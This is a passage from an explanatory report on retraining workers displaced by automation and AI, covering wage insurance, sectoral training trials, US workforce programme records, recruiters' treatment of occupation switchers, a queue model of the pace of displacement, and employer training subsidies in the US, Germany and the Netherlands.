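The programme also included wage insurance. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for two years, up to $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people above and below the age limit. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job soon afterwards and earned more in the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. Wage insurance involves no course, so it suits older workers with too few working years left to recover the cost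 of a long one.

The US Department of Labor has accepted no new petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance since 1 July 2022 because the programme's authorisation ran out. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for a decision, according to the department's fact sheet on the closure. Workers who qualified before the deadline keep their right to training. The department requests $28.8 million to serve them in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, compared with an appropriation of $790 million in 2017. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in March 2026 would revive and widen the programme.

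### Courses tied to particular industries

The best experimental results come from programmes that train people for jobs in one industry, such as information technology or health care, and work closely with employers there. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by the economist Lawrence Katz and three co-authors, reviews the randomised trials of these programmes. The programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, then assigned places by lottery, so the winners and losers were alike on average.

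The winners' earnings rose by between a little over a tenth and more than a third, depending on the programme, and the gains lasted. They came mostly from better-paid jobs, not from more people working. Katz and his co-authors point to certified skills that are useful to many employers. Becker's theory predicts that firms will be reluctant to pay to teach these skills.

These trials show that a course can raise pay, but their participants were low-wage workers, many of them young. An insurance clerk who has earned $50,000 for 15 years might still earn less after retraining for an entry-level technical job. Screening also raises the chance of success, as the aptitude tests did for Weinberg's insurers, but a government that wants to help every displaced worker cannot be so selective.

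### The main federal programme

Most federal help for American jobseekers comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 and is mainly help with looking for work. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined about 23 million completed periods of participation since 2017 and found that only about 5% of participants received any retraining.

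Among participants with adequate records, 45% returned to the industry they had come from and 27% to the same occupation. Few moved to less routine work. That is unsurprising, since 95% of participants had no training and returning to a familiar job at a different firm is often the quickest way to limit the loss. Pay rose for some, but people tend to join such programmes when their earnings are low. Someone who earned only $3,000 in the quarter before enrolling would probably have earned more a year later without help.

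Apprenticeships had the best results of any kind of training, but they accounted for only about 2% of the act's training in 2023–24. Jacobs and Canedy do not claim that apprenticeship caused the better results. Employers choose their apprentices and usually have jobs ready for them, so apprentices might have done better than other participants anyway.

Spending on each trainee is also small. Jacobs and Canedy put the cost of training vouchers at about $500 million a year for around 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. If training raised annual pay by a tenth of its cost, a good return for education, $2,500 of training would add $250 a year. At that rate, making up for a loss of $10,000 a year would take $100,000 of training. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used similar reasoning to conclude that public programmes were too small to offset much of what displaced workers lose.

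### What AI-exposed trainees gained

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) also examines this programme to see whether workers in jobs that AI could affect can retrain. It uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023. It classes an occupation as highly exposed if software could do more of its tasks than of the median occupation's. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were the most common examples.

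Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with someone who received only job-search help, left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad group of occupations, and had similar exposure to AI. They also took account of age, sex, education, location and receipt of public benefits. They then compared the pair's earnings in the three quarters before and the three quarters after the programme.

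| Trainees | Extra earnings per quarter, compared with people who got only job-search help (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Came from highly AI-exposed occupations | about $1,470 |
| Aimed for highly AI-exposed occupations | about $1,040 |

The first figure is about 14% of the trainees' earlier pay. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more than that. The second figure is 29% below the first, which Hyman and colleagues interpret as a penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work. However, they define "AI-intensive" jobs as ones that AI could affect, which include ordinary office work. A displaced cashier who trains as a bookkeeper counts as aiming for AI-intensive work, even if the course doesn't cover AI.

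A gain of $1,470 a quarter is $5,880 a year, more than twice the average cost of a voucher. The full cost is higher, because trainees also give up income while they study and may have had other grants. Still, a return that large is a reason to ask whether the trainees were similar to the workers they were matched with.

Everybody in the programme can get job-search help, but a caseworker has to approve training. Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes the choice of trainees partly random. But a conscientious caseworker would send the people most likely to finish a course, and those people would probably have found better jobs anyway. The strongest evidence against this concern is that trainees and non-trainees had similar earnings beforehand, even though Hyman and colleagues had not matched them on earnings. That makes large differences in ability less likely, but the two groups could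 still differ in determination after losing a job.

The sample is also much smaller than 1.6 million. States recorded occupations for only 22% of the training periods, and the main estimates use 108,215 of them. These estimates cover only people who had earnings in all six quarters, which excludes anyone who finished a course and found no work, though including those people hardly changed the estimated gain. Three quarters is also a short time to measure gains, since those from Trade Adjustment Assistance took years to appear and then faded.

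The positive results came mostly from the latest years, when employers were short of staff. In a later version of the study, with records for 2024 added, the gain for people from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. Training may therefore work best when jobs are plentiful and workers need it least.

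They also estimated that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI-retrainable", meaning that people who leave them can move into more AI-exposed work at higher pay. The results for individual trainees are less encouraging, with 26% to 28% doing at least as well as their match on both pay and AI exposure. About one in four would do so by chance if training had no effect and pay and exposure were unrelated.

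Few of the trainees could have lost their jobs to AI, since the records begin in 2012 and generative AI reached most offices only after 2022. Karen Ni, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette that people in the sample could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office. A customer service worker whose office closes can apply to other call centres, but if an AI system has taken over the work, those call centres may have bought the same system. The study therefore measures how well people from exposed occupations retrained while those occupations still had jobs.

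The trainees earned about $40,000 a year on average before the programme, so they are not typical of everyone whose work AI could affect. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median ability to cope. Another 6.1 million, about 4% of the workforce, are in highly exposed occupations whose workers are poorly placed to cope. Public programmes are likely to matter most to that group.

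### Whether firms will hire someone from another occupation

A displaced worker who completes a course still has to persuade an employer to hire them. RFBerlin's *Why Firms Hesitate to Hire Occupation Switchers* summarises a 2026 study in which four economists tracked how Swiss recruiters chose jobseekers to contact. The recruiters searched profiles of registered jobseekers on the public employment service's website and could click to contact them. The economists recorded about 407,000 searches between March and December 2017.

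Most jobseekers had listed several occupations, so the same person appeared in different searches. A former waiter might appear in recruiters' searches for both waiters and shop assistants. The economists could therefore compare how recruiters treated the same person as an insider and as an outsider, so differences in ability between people did not affect the comparison.

| Candidate from another occupation | How much less likely recruiters were to contact them than someone from the occupation |
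|---|---|
| Average | 7% |
| Very different occupation, no experience of the new one | 16% |
| Similar occupation, no experience of the new one | 11% |
| Some experience of the new occupation and a recognised qualification | about 3% |

To judge similarity, the economists compared the requirements in more than one million online job advertisements. Two advertisements for waiters shared an average of 9.3% of their requirements, compared with 8.2% for an advertisement for a waiter and one for a shop assistant. Recruiters seem to use a person's last occupation as a clue to their skills. After the economists adjusted for the overlap in requirements, the average gap fell from 7% to 2.8%.

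These penalties are modest. For every 100 insiders they would contact, recruiters would contact 84 equally good people from a very different occupation. However, the study did not observe how the same recruiters later chose between candidates at interviews. The jobseekers had also said they were willing to do the job, and some had done it before.

The table suggests that a certificate helps most alongside experience. A classroom course provides only the certificate, while an apprenticeship or work placement provides both. This may be one reason apprenticeships did best in the American records.

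Recruiters also became less strict when insiders were scarce, contacting outsiders at a rate of about 17%, compared with about 11% where insiders were plentiful. Candidates from similar occupations got most of the benefit. A bookkeeper could probably move into payroll work during a shortage of payroll clerks, but a shortage of electricians would help them much less.

### How much the speed of change matters

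Even good courses have a limited number of places. Levy Yeyati modeled what happens when workers lose their jobs faster than an economy can retrain them. In every version of the model, machines eventually do the same 35% of work tasks, and only the speed differs. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow version and 4.4 years in the fast one.

Displaced workers join a queue for retraining. The number who complete it each year is

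Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue and Z is the most that the system can handle in a year. The figure of 1.26 comes from American training records. It means that a worker takes about nine and a half months on average to train and find a job when there is no congestion.

At the retraining capacity Levy Yeyati uses for the main results, a country with 100 million workers could retrain 2.6 million of them a year. With one million people in the queue, the average time rises to 12 months, and with five million, to about 25 months. In the slow version, job losses peak at 2.6 million a year, which matches the capacity. In the fast version, they peak at almost 8.8 million.

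At any point, a worker in the queue can leave the labour force, for example by taking early retirement or a disability pension. Workers compare what they would get outside the labour force with what they can expect from waiting. A longer queue makes waiting less attractive, and so does a large inflow of retrained people into the same occupations, because it lowers pay there.

In the slow version, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26% in the fast one. About 31.5 million of the country's 100 million workers lose their jobs in each version, so the number who leave permanently rises from about 2.5 million to 8.2 million.

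Each displaced worker also makes the queue longer for everyone else. Levy Yeyati estimates that one more job loss at the peak costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. An employer deciding when to automate has no reason to count that cost. The fast transition brings the benefits of the technology sooner, but it is worth the harm only if the remaining adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%. Levy Yeyati takes two scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The higher one (9.4%) is above that threshold and the lower one (4.1%) is below it.

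The 26% depends on assumptions and is not a forecast. Nobody has measured how many people an economy can retrain in a year, and Levy Yeyati chose a capacity equal to the peak of the slow version. With half that capacity, the share who leave is 24% in the slow version and 45% in the fast one. The 35% of tasks and the shape of the queue formula are also assumptions, although an alternative queue formula gave similar results.

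The 8%, by contrast, comes from the January 2024 survey, when unemployment was low and layoffs were ordinary. The model uses it to predict how people would behave in a much larger wave of layoffs. The main results also treat training capacity as fixed, although governments and firms can add places. When Levy Yeyati let capacity grow by 5% a year, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast transition fell only from 7.2% to 6.5%.

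Even the slow version is fast by historical standards. At its peak, 2.6% of the workforce loses a job to machines each year, about five times the rate at which the share of German workers in routine jobs fell between 1992 and 2010. The fast version more closely resembles AT&T's conversion to dial, which displaced most of a town's operators at once.

### Paying for training before the layoff

Governments can also help workers while they still have a job, by changing the cost of training (T) or the cost of replacement (R). A worker who never loses the job avoids the queue and recruiters' doubts.

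California has subsidised employers' training since the early 1980s through its Employment Training Panel, a state agency that a small payroll tax finances. The agency pays the employer a fixed sum for each worker, but only after the worker has finished the course and stayed in the job for a set period, normally 90 days. If the payment is G, the employer receives it only when retraining succeeds, and the break-even condition becomes

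T < p(R + G)

If retraining a worker costs an employer $21,000 and replacing one costs $35,000, retraining pays on average when its chance of success is above 60%. A state payment of $7,000 for each success lowers that threshold to 50%. Paying the $7,000 in advance would lower it to 40%, but the state would then also pay for retraining that fails.

Germany introduced the Qualifizierungsgeld ("qualification allowance") in April 2024. The employer pays for the course, and the federal employment agency replaces 60% of the net pay the worker loses while training, or 67% for parents. The training must last more than 120 hours and prepare the worker for a lasting job at the same firm. Economic change must affect at least a fifth of the firm's staff, or a tenth in smaller firms, and the firm normally needs an agreement with its union or works council.

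Wages are often the largest part of T. If $12,000 of the $21,000 in the example is the worker's pay, and the employer adds nothing to the allowance, T falls to $9,000 and retraining breaks even at a 26% chance of success. If the employer tops the allowance up to roughly full pay, the break-even chance is about 40%.

There has been little time to see whether workers in the scheme keep their jobs in the long run. Its conditions direct the money to firms where jobs are changing, an advantage over a general subsidy. But firms with unions are the most likely to have the necessary agreement, and Battisti and colleagues found that these were the firms already moving routine workers into better jobs.

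A similar U.S. bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which four Democratic senators introduced in October 2026, would create "transition wages" for people in retraining. It would also change short-time compensation, which replaces part of the pay workers lose when an employer cuts hours instead of jobs. Since July 2026, a 2025 law has allowed Pell grants, which help low-income students, to cover job-training courses as short as eight weeks. This lowers the cost of training for workers but gives employers no added reason to keep them.

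Severance rules raise R without public spending, but they do not affect hiring. In a small computer simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026), AI still reduced human employment when dismissal was too expensive to be worthwhile, because firms filled vacancies with AI. The simulation is not meant to match any real labour market, but the Copilot study found the same pattern of fewer hires and no clear rise in departures.

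Any training subsidy risks paying for courses that firms would have provided anyway, though the extent can vary. In the late 1980s, Michigan gave one-off training grants to small and medium-sized manufacturers that were introducing new technology. In *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?* (1993), Harry Holzer and three co-authors compared firms that got a grant with firms that applied too late. The grants greatly increased hours of training in the year firms received them, so most of the money did not replace what firms would have spent.

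A Dutch experiment gave less encouraging results. *The Impact of Training Vouchers on Low-Skilled Workers* (Hidalgo, Oosterbeek and Webbink, 2014) reports on a lottery for €1,000 training vouchers. Over two years, the vouchers raised the share of workers who took a course by almost 20 percentage points, from 45%. Almost 60% of the spending went to people who would have trained without a voucher, and wages did not clearly rise. These results do not contradict those from Michigan, where the grants went to firms rather than workers.

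The cost of this waste depends on how many extra workers firms retrain because of the subsidy. Suppose a firm has 100 workers at risk and would retrain 40 without help. With a subsidy of $7,000 per worker, it retrains 60. The state pays $420,000 to retrain 20 extra workers, or $21,000 each, which is cheap if retraining spares each of them a loss close to $220,000. If the firm would have retrained 58 of the 60 anyway, the same $420,000 retrains only two extra workers, at $210,000 each.

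AI increases the risk that public subsidies will fund training firms would have paid for anyway, because many firms already pay for short sessions that teach staff to use AI software. A subsidy for any course with "AI" in its title would mostly fund those sessions. Germany excludes them by requiring subsidized courses to last at least 120 hours.
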